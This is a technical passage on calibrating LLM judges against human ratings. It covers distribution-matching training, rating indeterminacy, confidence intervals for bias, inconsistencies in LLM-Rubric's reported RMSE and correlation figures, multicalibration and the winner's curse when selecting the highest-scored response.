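Appendix K avoids this objection because it compares predictions with individual judges' ratings. Hashemi and colleagues cite the 2022 paper to support modelling judges separately.

As an alternative, Baan, Aziz and colleagues propose comparing the predicted distribution with the human distribution for each text. This test is stricter than even full calibration, which a constant prediction can satisfy. A small distance between the two distributions also limits the error in each text's expected score. On a four-point scale, a distance of 0.05 allows an error of at most 0.15 points, because at worst 5% of the probability moves from one end of the scale to the other. But the human distribution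 is hard to estimate without many ratings per text.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) reply in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that calibration is still useful if it is measured against a randomly drawn annotator's answer instead of the majority label. In an artificial dataset where annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against randomly drawn answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

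Other experiments show the same conflict. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found that fitting temperatures to single labels gave worse predictions of human distributions than fitting them to the distributions themselves, in all nine comparisons. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), temperature scaling reduced one model's conventional calibration error from 0.193 to 0.079 but moved its predictions further from the annotators' distributions.

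The 2022 paper makes a convincing case against majority labels but not against calibration itself. The five kinds of calibration defined earlier use an individual rating as Y, and the oracle satisfies all five.

### Training judges on the pool's distribution

A system can also learn from people's disagreement directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce the distribution of human answers. They used four datasets, including SummEval, where experts and crowd workers rate news summaries from 1 to 5, and held out 20% of each for testing. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

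sum over y of p(y) × log[p(y) ÷ q(y)],

where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. It is zero for a perfect match and large when the model gives little probability to ratings that people chose. On SummEval, Qwen's divergence was 4.94 before training, 0.74 after training on the most common rating and 0.52 after training on the distribution. Llama's figures were 3.60, 0.59 and 0.51.

Part of the training still favours the most common rating. In the settings Chen and colleagues use for their robustness tests, the loss has a weight of 0.8 on the KL divergence and 0.2 on predicting that rating. They include the second term for stability. If 30% of people give a 1 and 70% give a 4, the model minimises the loss by predicting 24% and 76%, which makes the expected score 3.28 instead of 3.1. The researchers also train against small worst-case changes to the human distribution so that the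 model doesn't fit the noise in a few ratings, and this can shift the target further.

Leaving out the term for the most common rating raised the divergence on SummEval only from 0.52 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.51 to 0.58 for Llama. An evaluator who cares most about bias might accept these increases, although the study doesn't report bias and a divergence of 0.5 is far too large to rule out a substantial one. The raters also include both experts and crowd workers, so a distribution fitted to all of them may match neither group.

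In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response B to response A. They trained one version of each model on 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each, and another on 50,000 comparisons with one label each. They trained the second version by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the probability the model stated and y is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when p equals the share of annotators who prefer B.

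On 1,000 held-out comparisons with ten labels each, the probabilities taken directly from Gemma-2-9B's tokens had a mean squared error of 0.116. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.084, training on the ten-label data to 0.097, and reinforcement learning to 0.076. Temperature scaling had a slightly lower calibration error than reinforcement learning, 0.083 against 0.088. The researchers conclude that many single labels are a better use of a fixed budget than fewer comparisons with ten labels each. But the training method also differed, so the number of labels may not explain the result.

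More importantly, the labels came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, rather than from people. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn a distribution of preferences, but not how closely that distribution would match a human population.

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, used human ratings from 14 benchmarks and left the language model's weights unchanged. At one layer of the model, their method adds a correction to the internal numbers that represent the text, and the remaining layers turn the result into rating probabilities. For ordered ratings, they trained the correction on individual ratings with the ranked probability score,

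sum over t of (F(t) − [1 if the rating is t or lower, otherwise 0])².

For example, if the predicted probabilities of ratings 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, and a judge gives a 2, the score is 0.1² + 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.59. Lower scores are better, and the average score is lowest when each tail probability equals the share of judges' ratings in that tail.

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures the mismatch on held-out items, from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. The values below are averages over the 14 benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge.

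| Method | Average distance from human distributions |
|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling fitted to human distributions | 0.476 |
| Best adjustment of the output probabilities | 0.377 |
| Human-residual steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning, based on Chen and colleagues' method | 0.338 |

Steering performed nearly as well as fine-tuning while training about 88 times fewer weights. It also raised the expected score's average rank correlation with mean human ratings from 0.449 to 0.579, although Lyu and colleagues didn't train it on mean ratings. But adjusting the model's output achieved most of the same reduction in distance without steering. The best such adjustment, Dirichlet calibration, reduced the distance by 0.188, compared with 0.213 for steering. It is a more flexible form of the intercept adjustment described earlier.

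The correction needs human ratings for each criterion, and it transferred poorly between benchmarks in preliminary experiments. A smaller distance from the pool's distribution also doesn't guarantee an unbiased average, because the remaining errors may not cancel.

### When a judge would accept several ratings

Even a single judge may find more than one rating reasonable but have to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider this case in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for it.

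Suppose 20% of people consider a comment clearly toxic, 40% consider it clearly not toxic, and 40% find both answers reasonable. If a quarter of that last group choose "toxic", 30% of all answers are "toxic", although 60% of people would accept that answer. The share would also be 30% if nobody found both answers reasonable and 30% considered the comment toxic. A system can predict the recorded answers without bias in both cases, but we can't tell from those answers how many people would accept "toxic".

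Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings. The dataset doesn't record whether people found more than one answer reasonable, so the researchers assumed that some share of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", and they varied that share. They then checked how often each model would make the same decision as people about whether to block a comment.

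When the share was assumed to be zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on only 6%. When it was assumed to be 30%, Sonnet agreed on 55% and Mistral Small on 84%. Selecting by the usual test, agreement with the most common answer, gives Sonnet in both cases, although its agreement with people in the second is about 34% lower than Mistral Small's. Because the share is an assumption, the experiment can't show which model is better, but it shows how much the comparison depends on information that the ratings lack.

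The researchers recommend letting people select every answer they find reasonable, or adding an option such as "maybe" with clear instructions for when to use it. An evaluator with a four-point rubric could similarly let judges mark both 2 and 3. To compute the expected score, the evaluator would then need a rule for turning such answers into numbers, for example by counting "both 2 and 3" as 2.5.

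### The noise in a few ratings per text

Even a perfect prediction looks wrong when each text has only a few ratings. Suppose 30% of all judges would give a text a 1 and 70% would give it a 4, and the system predicts exactly those shares. The average distance between its prediction and the observed shares, on the scale from 0 to 1 used for ChaosNLI, is 0.21 with three ratings, 0.11 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. Baan, Aziz and colleagues therefore compared RoBERTa with distributions estimated from 20 randomly chosen human answers per item, to see how much error sampling alone would cause.

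The same noise affects the other studies. In Li and colleagues' test with ten labels per comparison, a perfect judge could still have a mean squared error of up to 0.025. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a decision based on one rating differed from the decision based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. Majority labels are unstable too, and Lyu and colleagues note that 100 annotations per item changed the original majority label for 25% to 32% of items in two parts of ChaosNLI, though its creators had selected the items in both parts for disagreement.

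Fitting a distribution doesn't require many ratings per text, because the log loss for one randomly chosen rating equals, on average, the loss against the full distribution of ratings. Tao and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to one randomly drawn annotation per example and matched the results from full distributions on all four benchmarks, two of which used simulated annotators.

Estimating the average bias doesn't require repeated ratings, because the noise in individual ratings averages out across texts. Suppose the signed errors have a variance of 0.6, of which 0.2 comes from differences between texts. The estimated bias then has a standard error of 0.032 with one rating for each of 600 texts, and 0.041 with three ratings for each of 200 texts. An evaluator who only wants the average bias should therefore spread the ratings over as many texts as possible, and collect repeated ratings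 only to learn how much people disagree about particular texts.

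## What tests on held-out ratings show

Hashemi and colleagues tested their method on held-out ratings in 2024, but they didn't report the mean signed error. Their published figures still limit how large the bias can be, although some contradict each other.

### The LLM-Rubric experiment

The researchers picked 50 topics from common Bing searches about Azure. For each topic, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one conversation for each of five assistants, playing both the user and the assistant. One assistant had no documents, and the other four used web pages the researchers had collected. With three judges per conversation, this gave 750 questionnaires. The researchers dropped nine in which the judge answered that the text wasn't a conversation between a user and an assistant, leaving 741.

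The 223 real conversations involved only three of the assistants. One of the 13 judges took part in each conversation and gave it its only rating.

The table gives the results for overall satisfaction. The network's figures for synthetic conversations come from five-fold cross-validation. For the real conversations, the researchers trained the network on all the synthetic ones.

| Method | RMSE, synthetic | RMSE, real | Correlation, synthetic | Correlation, real |
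|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rating | 1.499 | 1.427 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Same guess every time | 0.82 | 0.82 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5's most likely rating | 0.984 | 1.186 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| GPT-3.5's raw expected score | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.182 | 0.143 |
| Calibration network, satisfaction question only | 0.801 | 0.784 | 0.198 | 0.211 |
| Calibration network, all nine questions | 0.396 | 0.422 | 0.401 | 0.350 |

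Fitting the network to GPT-3.5's answers to the satisfaction question alone brought the RMSE just below that of the constant guess. Adding the other eight questions roughly halved the RMSE. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so its raw figures are a poor guide to current models.

On the real conversations, the RMSE rose from 0.422 to 0.493 without the second training phase, to 0.525 without the first, and to 0.601 without the judge-specific weights. The most important rubric question was whether the assistant's claims have citations, and leaving it out raised the RMSE to 0.573. Leaving out the question about redundancy made almost no difference (0.424). Giving the network each judge's true answers to the other eight questions lowered the RMSE to 0.289.

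The method doesn't seem to need much data. It already performed reasonably well with a random 20% of the training ratings (about 150), and it stopped improving noticeably somewhere between 80% and 100%.

For the redundancy question, the published figures prove that GPT-3.5's raw scores were biased. People gave the real conversations an average of 3.46 on this question, with a standard deviation of 0.70. The raw expected score had an RMSE of 1.726, which is a mean squared error of 2.98, and a correlation of only 0.03 with the ratings. With so little correlation, the scatter of the human ratings accounts for about 0.5 of that error. The other 2.5 is the average squared distance between the expected scores and 3.46. Scores between 1 and 4 can be that far away only if they average 2.86 or less, and they can average 2.86 only if every score is exactly 1 or 4. That is unlikely, so the raw scores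 were at least 0.6 points too low on average, and probably more.

For satisfaction, the errors are much smaller, and the figures don't settle whether the raw scores were biased.

### Errors too small for the correlations

The RMSE and the correlation of the full method don't fit together. Let s be the standard deviation of the human ratings, u the standard deviation of the expected scores, and r the correlation between the two. Writing out the variance of the errors gives

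mean squared error = bias² + u² + s² − 2·r·u·s

= bias² + (u − r·s)² + s²·(1 − r²).

The first two terms of the last line can't be negative, so

RMSE ≥ s × √(1 − r²).

In words, a weak correlation leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained, and the RMSE has to include it.

The best constant guess is the mean rating, and its RMSE is the standard deviation of the ratings, so s is about 0.82. With a correlation of 0.401 on the synthetic conversations, the RMSE must be at least 0.82 × 0.916 = 0.75. Hashemi and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.396, which would require a correlation of at least 0.88.

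Using 0.82 for s favors the method. The averages and standard deviations that the paper gives for each assistant imply that s is closer to 0.87, which would raise the minimum to 0.80.

The same kind of figures give s = 0.79 for the real conversations. The next table compares each reported RMSE with the lowest value possible given its correlation.

| Method, on real conversations | Correlation | Reported RMSE | Lowest possible RMSE |
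|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating | 0.106 | 1.186 | 0.79 |
| Raw expected score | 0.143 | 0.901 | 0.79 |
| Network, satisfaction question only | 0.211 | 0.784 | 0.78 |
| Network, all nine questions | 0.350 | 0.422 | 0.74 |
| … without judge-specific weights | 0.198 | 0.601 | 0.78 |
| … without the question on whether claims have citations | 0.075 | 0.573 | 0.79 |
| … with the judge's true answers to the other questions | 0.717 | 0.289 | 0.55 |

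Only the results in the first three of the seven rows are possible. The sixth row is the most striking because its predictions are almost unrelated to the ratings, yet their reported error is 30% smaller than that of a constant guess.

One possible explanation is that the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each judge and then averaged the results. If judges differed greatly in their average ratings, a network could have a low RMSE by predicting those averages well, even if it barely distinguished between the conversations that any one judge rated. But the network with only the satisfaction question also has judge-specific weights, so it could have learned the same averages, yet its RMSE is about 0.8. The paper also describes the correlation as a test of ranking conversation-judge pairs, which suggests that it was calculated once over all pairs.

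Averaging over the judges of each conversation wouldn't explain the mismatch either, because the real conversations have only one judge each. A missing square root wouldn't explain it, because if 0.422 were the mean squared error, the RMSE would be 0.65, still below 0.74. A mean absolute error could be as low as 0.422 with a correlation of 0.350, but the constant guess's error of 0.82 in the same comparison looks like an RMSE, because it matches the standard deviation of the ratings.

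It is still unclear why the versions of the network that use several questions fall below the minimum when the simpler methods don't. At least one of the two sets of figures must be wrong, or describe something other than what the paper says. Hashemi and colleagues released their code and data, so recomputing both sets from the same predictions should settle the question.

The researchers conclude from the RMSE that the method explains about three quarters of the variance in human ratings. But with a correlation of 0.40, no linear adjustment of the scores could explain more than 16%.

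It matters less for bias. If the expected scores are mean-calibrated, then u = r·s and the bias is zero, so the RMSE is at its minimum. A mean-calibrated system could therefore have a correlation of 0.40 and an RMSE of 0.75, or a correlation of 0.88 and an RMSE of 0.40. However, the half-point limit on bias comes from the RMSE, so it rises to 0.75 points if the true RMSE is 0.75.

Where the two figures do fit together, they give a tighter limit than the RMSE alone:

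bias² ≤ RMSE² − s²·(1 − r²).

The bias on real conversations is at most about 0.15 points for the network with only the satisfaction question, allowing for rounding in the published figures, and at most about 0.45 for the raw expected score. The one-question network barely distinguishes good conversations from bad ones, but the RMSE and correlation are stronger evidence of a lack of bias for it than for the full method.

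### What the calibration check covers

The full method's reliability diagrams give stronger evidence about it. Their smECE values are below 0.05, which means the bias is at most 0.20 points. But Hashemi and colleagues made these diagrams only for the synthetic conversations, using predictions from cross-validation.

Cross-validation is a weak test of whether a system's predictions are right on average. Suppose the five equal-sized parts of a dataset have average ratings of 2.6, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2, and a system always predicts the average of the four parts it was fitted on. Its errors on the held-out parts are +0.375, +0.125, 0, −0.125 and −0.375, which average to zero, as they would for any five parts of equal size. If all the ratings in the dataset happened to be unusually high, the system would be biased on new texts, but its mean error in cross-validation would still be zero.

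The calibration network's errors won't cancel exactly, because it does more than predict a constant and early stopping can leave its averages slightly off. But its fitted intercepts still pull its average prediction toward the average rating, as fitting a constant would. A mean signed error close to zero under cross-validation would therefore mainly confirm that the fitting worked.

The reliability diagrams would reveal overconfidence as well as errors in the average, so they are good evidence that the network's probabilities are sensible for conversations like those in its training data.

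The real conversations would have been a better test of bias, because they played no part in training and come from a somewhat different population. Judges gave them 2.76 for satisfaction on average, compared with about 2.86 for the synthetic ones, so a constant guess based on the training data would be about 0.1 points too high. The mean signed error would show whether the network corrects for this, and the researchers could have calculated it from the predictions they already had.

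### A direct test for bias

A direct test uses new texts and ratings that played no part in fitting the system. The evaluator averages the signed errors in the expected score, then does the same for the tail probabilities. If F(2) is the predicted probability of a rating of 2 or lower, its error is F(2) − 1 when the rating is 1 or 2, and F(2) when the rating is 3 or 4. The average of these errors is the tail bias b(2). On a four-point scale, the results should include b(1), b(2) and b(3), because these biases can cancel in the average error of the expected score.

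The harder part is the confidence interval. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the errors by the square root of their number, which assumes that the errors are independent. But if the system overrates a text, its errors for all the judges of that text tend to be too high. If it overrates a strict judge's satisfaction, its errors for all that judge's ratings tend to be too high. When each judge rates the same number of texts, and each text has the same number of judges, the variance of the mean error is about

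variance between texts ÷ number of texts

+ variance between judges ÷ number of judges

+ remaining variance ÷ number of ratings.

Suppose the errors have a total variance of 0.56, with 0.10 from differences between texts, 0.04 from differences between judges and 0.42 from everything else. A variance of 0.04 between judges means the system is typically off by 0.2 points for any one judge. The table shows the standard error for three designs.

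| Design | Ratings | Standard error if errors were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 texts, 3 judges each, from a pool of 24 | 750 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| 750 texts, 1 judge each, from a pool of 24 | 750 | 0.027 | 0.049 |
| 500 texts, 3 judges each, from a pool of 100 | 1,500 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

The first design is about the size of the training set in *LLM-RUBRIC*. Its 95% interval would be roughly ±0.10 points, twice as wide as the usual formula gives. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 24 judges, so spreading the same ratings over more texts would hardly narrow the interval. An evaluator who wants to generalise to other judges needs more judges.

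But the evaluator may care only about the judges in the pool, for example if they are the company's own quality reviewers. Then the differences between judges are part of what the evaluator is measuring, and the standard error for the first design falls to 0.031.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know these variances in advance, and judges rate different numbers of texts. A bootstrap handles both problems. The evaluator randomly draws 24 judges from the original 24 with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and resamples the texts the same way. The evaluator then recalculates the mean error, weighting each rating by the number of times its judge was drawn multiplied by the number of times its text was drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This method overestimates the uncertainty because it counts the noise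 in single ratings about three times. In the first design, it would give a standard error of about 0.06 instead of 0.051.

Hashemi and colleagues suggest a similar bootstrap over judges and texts for the uncertainty bands on their dashboard. Their version resamples the network's own predictions, so the bands assume that the network is right, as they point out. A bootstrap of signed errors doesn't need that assumption because it uses actual human ratings.

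To test whether a system is close enough to unbiased, the evaluator should decide beforehand how much bias is acceptable and check that the whole interval lies within that range. An interval that merely includes zero isn't enough, since a small enough test will always produce one. If the limit is 0.1 points, an unbiased system would hardly ever pass under the first design, where the interval is about ±0.10, but would usually pass under the design with 100 judges, where it is about ±0.06.

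Measuring errors in the tails of the predicted distribution takes at least as much data. If 30% of ratings are a 1 or a 2, then 750 independent ratings estimate that share with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, and differences between judges widen the margin.

### Ranking without a scale

Several studies from 2026 used human ratings or similar reference scores to correct LLM judges, then tested the judges on held-out data. Their measures differ, and some can't detect bias.

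In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) looked only at ranking. Their method asks a judge for an overall score, then asks again with an instruction to give some quality more or less weight. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a news summary a 6 out of 10. It gave the same summary a 5 when told to put more weight on coverage of the article's important content, and a 7 when told to put less weight on this. The researchers collected these score changes for several qualities and used human ratings to learn how to combine them into a correction.

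The tests used 1,600 summaries of 100 articles and always held out whole articles. The rank correlation with expert ratings, computed within each article and then averaged, rose from 0.654 to 0.705 for Jev and from 0.693 to 0.706 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a collection of short stories, the correlation rose from 0.459 to 0.599 for Jev and from 0.462 to 0.546 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results don't show whether the judge's scores are biased. Before fitting the correction, Yamamoto and Kuroki subtract each article's average from both the judge's scores and the human ratings, and rescale the ratings to the same spread as the scores. If the judge scored every summary two points too high, the subtraction would remove that error, so the results wouldn't reveal it. They note that the corrected scores need not lie on the human rating scale. An evaluator could still use them to choose the best of 16 summaries,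 but couldn't average them to estimate human satisfaction.

### Agreement that rewards the wrong spread

Rulers, the system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), returns scores on the human scale. It turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, and a language model answers each item with 0, 1 or 2 and cites evidence from the text. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored texts combines the answers into one number. Rulers then replaces this number with the human score at the same rank. For example, if 10% of the 200 texts have the lowest human score, the 10% with the lowest predictions receive that score.

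This step matches the share of each score on the 200 texts, apart from ties and rounding, so it also matches the average. Sampling error remains on new texts. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 200 scores has a standard error of 0.07 points.

The main measure of success is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On student essays scored with GPT-4o mini, kappa was 0.458 when the model gave a score directly, 0.541 when Hong and colleagues put those scores through the same regression and matching as Rulers, and 0.708 for Rulers. So adjusting the scores using human scores accounts for about a third of the gain, and the checklist and evidence account for the rest. On summaries, however, Rulers did worse than an existing checklist method with both Llama models tested.

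Kappa does fall when scores are biased, but it doesn't separate bias from other errors. In the notation used above, it equals

2·r·u·s ÷ (u² + s² + bias²).

Suppose the scores and the human ratings each have a standard deviation of 1 point, and their correlation is 0.70. Kappa is then 0.70. Adding a bias of 0.3 points lowers kappa to 0.67, and so does reducing the correlation to 0.67, so a reader can't tell from kappa alone whether the scores are biased or less correlated with the ratings.

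Selecting for high kappa also favors scores that are too spread out. For a given correlation, kappa is highest when the scores vary as much as the human ratings do, which the matching step ensures. But if the correlation is 0.70 and the relationship is linear, texts that score 1 point above average receive human ratings that are, on average, only 0.7 points above average. Such scores are unbiased on average but not mean-calibrated. Multiplying each score's distance from the average by 0.7 would fix this and reduce the mean squared error from 0.60 to 0.51, but it would lower kappa from 0.70 to 0.66. An evaluator who picks the system with the highest kappa may therefore reject the better-calibrated expected scores.

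Hong and colleagues also plot the distribution of the scores next to that of the human ratings and treat a close match as a sign of quality. Correct expected scores would not match closely, because they vary less than individual ratings.

### Calibration error without a sign

JudgeMoE, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, combines the rating distributions of six small open models. A small network trained on human scores sets each model's weight for each text. The system then takes a weighted geometric mean of the distributions and calculates the expected score.

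The researchers mainly report rank correlations, but they also checked mean calibration directly by sorting the expected scores into ten bins and comparing the average score in each bin with the average human rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap over ten tests (five datasets, each with two rating scales) was 0.059 for JudgeMoE, 0.212 for the best single model and 0.179 for the six models weighted equally.

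Like smECE, the average gap bounds the size of the bias but doesn't give its direction. A gap of 0.059 corresponds to 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so JudgeMoE's bias was at most 0.24 points in a typical test. For helpfulness ratings, the bound is 0.05 points.

The paper's comparisons for individual datasets include every text in those datasets, far more than the test sets contain, so JudgeMoE's advantage there may partly come from texts it had trained on. JudgeMoE also learned from human scores, while the single models had no adjustment to the human scale. Fitting an intercept or an isotonic correction for each single model would probably remove some of the advantage.

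The results also show that better calibration did not always come with better ranking. On ratings of conversations, a pool with fixed weights ranked responses better than JudgeMoE on the five-point scale, with a correlation of 0.493 against 0.436. But its calibration gap, averaged over the two rating scales, was almost four times as large (0.212 against 0.056). On translations, JudgeMoE's average gap was only 0.053, although its rank correlation on the five-point scale was 0.04. Its scores were therefore close to the average human rating at each score level, but those on the five-point scale were almost useless for telling good translations from bad ones.

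### Measuring the offset itself

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports the mean signed error separately from the size of individual errors and the shape of the score distribution. The study compares two ways of correcting a biased judge. One fits a straight line,

corrected score = α + β × judge's score,

with Bayesian estimates of α and β. The other uses a neural network that can learn a curve.

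Before correction, the judge scored the 200 responses in the test set an average of 0.71 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Correction | Examples used for fitting | Size of mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.035 | 0.356 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.041 | 0.359 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.076 | 0.340 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.039 | 0.320 |

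Both methods removed nearly all of the bias with only 100 examples. More examples made the neural network's individual scores more accurate, but not the straight line's, because a straight line can't fit a curve. The straight line also left the correlation with the reference scores unchanged at 0.896, because shifting and stretching scores doesn't affect correlation.

The remaining errors in the table are too small to rank the methods by bias. The scores scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of about 0.47, so the mean of 200 errors has a standard error of about 0.03. Morandi repeated the straight-line correction with 50 random splits of the data. With 1,500 examples, the mean signed error averaged 0.000 with a standard deviation of 0.034, about what chance would produce.

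However, the experiment used no human ratings or real judge. The reference scores came from GPT-4, and Morandi simulated the judge's scores by applying a formula that lowered the reference scores, compressed their scale and added noise. The examples for fitting and testing also came from the same random sample, so the conditions for removing bias were ideal. The study confirms that a fitted correction removes a constant offset when nothing else changes, as expected from the theory. It doesn't show how large a real LLM judge's offset is, or whether a correction would still work on texts collected later.

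## When an unbiased average misleads, and how fresh human ratings correct it

A system's scores can be unbiased on average over one population of texts and biased over another. The system can therefore pass a test for bias on held-out ratings and still mislead an evaluator who compares two chatbots, picks the best of several responses or scores next month's conversations. These uses involve, respectively, one chatbot's texts, the texts with the highest scores, and texts written after the evaluator fitted the system.

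### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a company compares chatbots A and B on equal numbers of conversations. Human judges would give A an average of 2.9 and B an average of 3.0, but the model's expected scores average 3.1 for A and 2.8 for B. The expected scores are 0.2 too high for A and 0.2 too low for B, so the bias over all conversations is zero. But A appears 0.3 points better than B when it is 0.1 points worse. This 0.4-point error leads the company to keep the worse chatbot.

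Full calibration doesn't prevent this, because it groups texts only by their predictions. The constant prediction described earlier is fully calibrated, yet it would give two chatbots the same average score even if people rated them 0.4 points apart.

Hashemi and colleagues recommend checking calibration within important subsets of the data. For example, an essay-grading system might systematically underestimate the ideas of students who write in a particular dialect. The researchers expect a network trained by maximum likelihood to stay calibrated within each user category, judge or topic that is common enough in the training data. The intercept argument supports this for judges, because each judge has a separate intercept. Topics and user categories don't have their own intercepts, so training doesn't force errors to cancel within them.

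### Multicalibration

Hashemi and colleagues also mention multicalibration as a way to build the requirement into the system. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires correct averages in many possibly overlapping groups at once. For example, one conversation can belong to the groups "chatbot A", "questions about storage" and "long conversations". In its full form, multicalibration requires mean calibration within every group, so that A's conversations with an expected score of 2.9 also average 2.9. Resin and colleagues describe it as a way to strengthen full calibration by using information other than the prediction.

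The usual algorithm starts with an existing system and a list of groups:

1. Compare the average prediction with the average human rating in each group, or at each score level within each group.
2. Find a group where the two differ by more than a set tolerance.
3. Shift the predictions for that group by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group exceeds the tolerance.

The corrections must be repeated because correcting one group's scores can introduce errors in another's. Suppose scores are 0.2 too high for questions about networking and 0.2 too low for questions about storage. Each topic makes up half of the questions, but 80% of chatbot A's conversations are about networking and 80% of chatbot B's are about storage. A's scores are then 0.12 too high on average, and B's are 0.12 too low. Correcting the scores by chatbot first leaves the networking scores 0.13 too high on average. Correcting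 them by topic next leaves A's scores 0.08 too low on average. The errors shrink with each round and eventually fall below any tolerance.

The procedure always ends, because every correction lowers the mean squared error of the scores. If a group contains a share w of the texts and its scores are too high by e on average, subtracting e from them lowers the mean squared error by w × e². Suppose the algorithm corrects only groups with at least 10% of the texts and an average error of at least 0.2. Each correction then lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. A system that starts with a mean squared error of 0.60 needs at most 150 corrections, since the error can't fall below zero.

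Measuring bias within groups takes many human ratings. If signed errors have a standard deviation of 0.75, measuring one group's bias to within 0.1 points takes about 220 independent ratings. If that group makes up 5% of the texts, getting that many ratings from a random sample requires rating about 4,300 texts. Testing 100 groups also produces false alarms, and guarding against them roughly triples the number of ratings per group, to about 680. Checking each score level separately multiplies the number again.

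The data in *LLM-RUBRIC* would be enough to correct bias for only a few groups. With about 148 ratings for each of the five assistants, a 95% confidence interval for an assistant's bias would be about ±0.12 points, even if we treat the ratings as independent. With about 15 ratings for each of the 50 topics, it would be about ±0.38, so an algorithm that corrected every topic would mostly fit noise.

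Another problem with correcting scores separately for each chatbot is that the same text could get a different score depending on which chatbot wrote it. Hashemi and colleagues would hide a text's author from the network when comparing authors, so that the score depends only on the text. An evaluator can follow that rule and still compare the chatbots fairly by correcting each chatbot's average, not the individual scores.

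### Choosing the text with the highest score

Suppose a chatbot writes four candidate responses to a question, and human judges would give each of them an average of 3. A scoring system predicts 2.5 or 3.5 for each response, with the toss of a fair coin. Its predictions average 3, so they are unbiased. The chatbot sends the response with the highest prediction. At least one of the four gets a 3.5 with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16, so the highest prediction averages

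3.5 × 15/16 + 2.5 × 1/16 = 3.44.

The response the chatbot sends still averages 3. Choosing the highest prediction favours responses the system has overrated, which is often called the winner's curse. The overrating grows with the number of candidates. If equally good responses have prediction errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest prediction is too high by 0.51 points on average with 4 candidates, 0.88 with 16 and 1.25 with 100.

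Appendix K proposes this kind of selection, in which a chatbot would generate several candidates and send the one with the highest expected reward. Hashemi and colleagues write that the expected reward "will be unbiased". Under marginal calibration, that is correct on average over all candidates, but the coin example shows that it can be false for the candidate with the highest prediction.

The coin's predictions are poor, since responses predicted at 3.5 average only 3, but even full calibration isn't enough. Suppose the four responses to each question are equally good, and judges give all four a 4 on half of the questions and a 2 on the other half. The system gets a separate hint about each response, which is right 75% of the time. When the hint points to a 4, the system predicts a 4 with probability 0.75 and a 2 with probability 0.25, for an expected score of 3.5. When the hint points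 to a 2, it predicts the reverse, for an expected score of 2.5. These predictions are fully calibrated.

The highest of the four predictions now averages 3.34, but the chosen response averages 3, because choosing among equally good responses can't improve the result. The error is largest when the predictions disagree. If one response is predicted at 3.5 and the other three at 2.5, the three bad hints reduce the chance that all four responses are good to 10%, so the chosen response averages 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2.

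The problem disappears if the four responses vary in quality independently, because the hints about the other three then contain no information about the chosen one.

| Predictions and responses | Average rating of responses predicted at 3.5 | Highest of four predictions | Actual rating of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses, all responses average 3 | 3.0 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Fully calibrated, responses to a question equally good | 3.5 | 3.34 | 3.00 |
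| Fully calibrated, responses vary independently | 3.5 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Resin and colleagues point out that a fully calibrated prediction is ideal relative to the information in that prediction alone. A choice among candidates uses more information, namely the predictions for all of them. The claim in Appendix K therefore needs a stronger condition: for every candidate j,

E[Yⱼ, given m₁, m₂, …, mₖ] = mⱼ,

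where m₁ to mₖ are the expected scores of all k candidates. In words, a candidate's expected score must still be right on average once we know the scores of its rivals. The proof is short. Any given set of predictions determines which candidate the chatbot sends, and by the condition, that candidate's average rating equals its prediction. Averaging over all sets of predictions preserves the equality. For a general reward, the same condition must hold with the reward in place of the rating.

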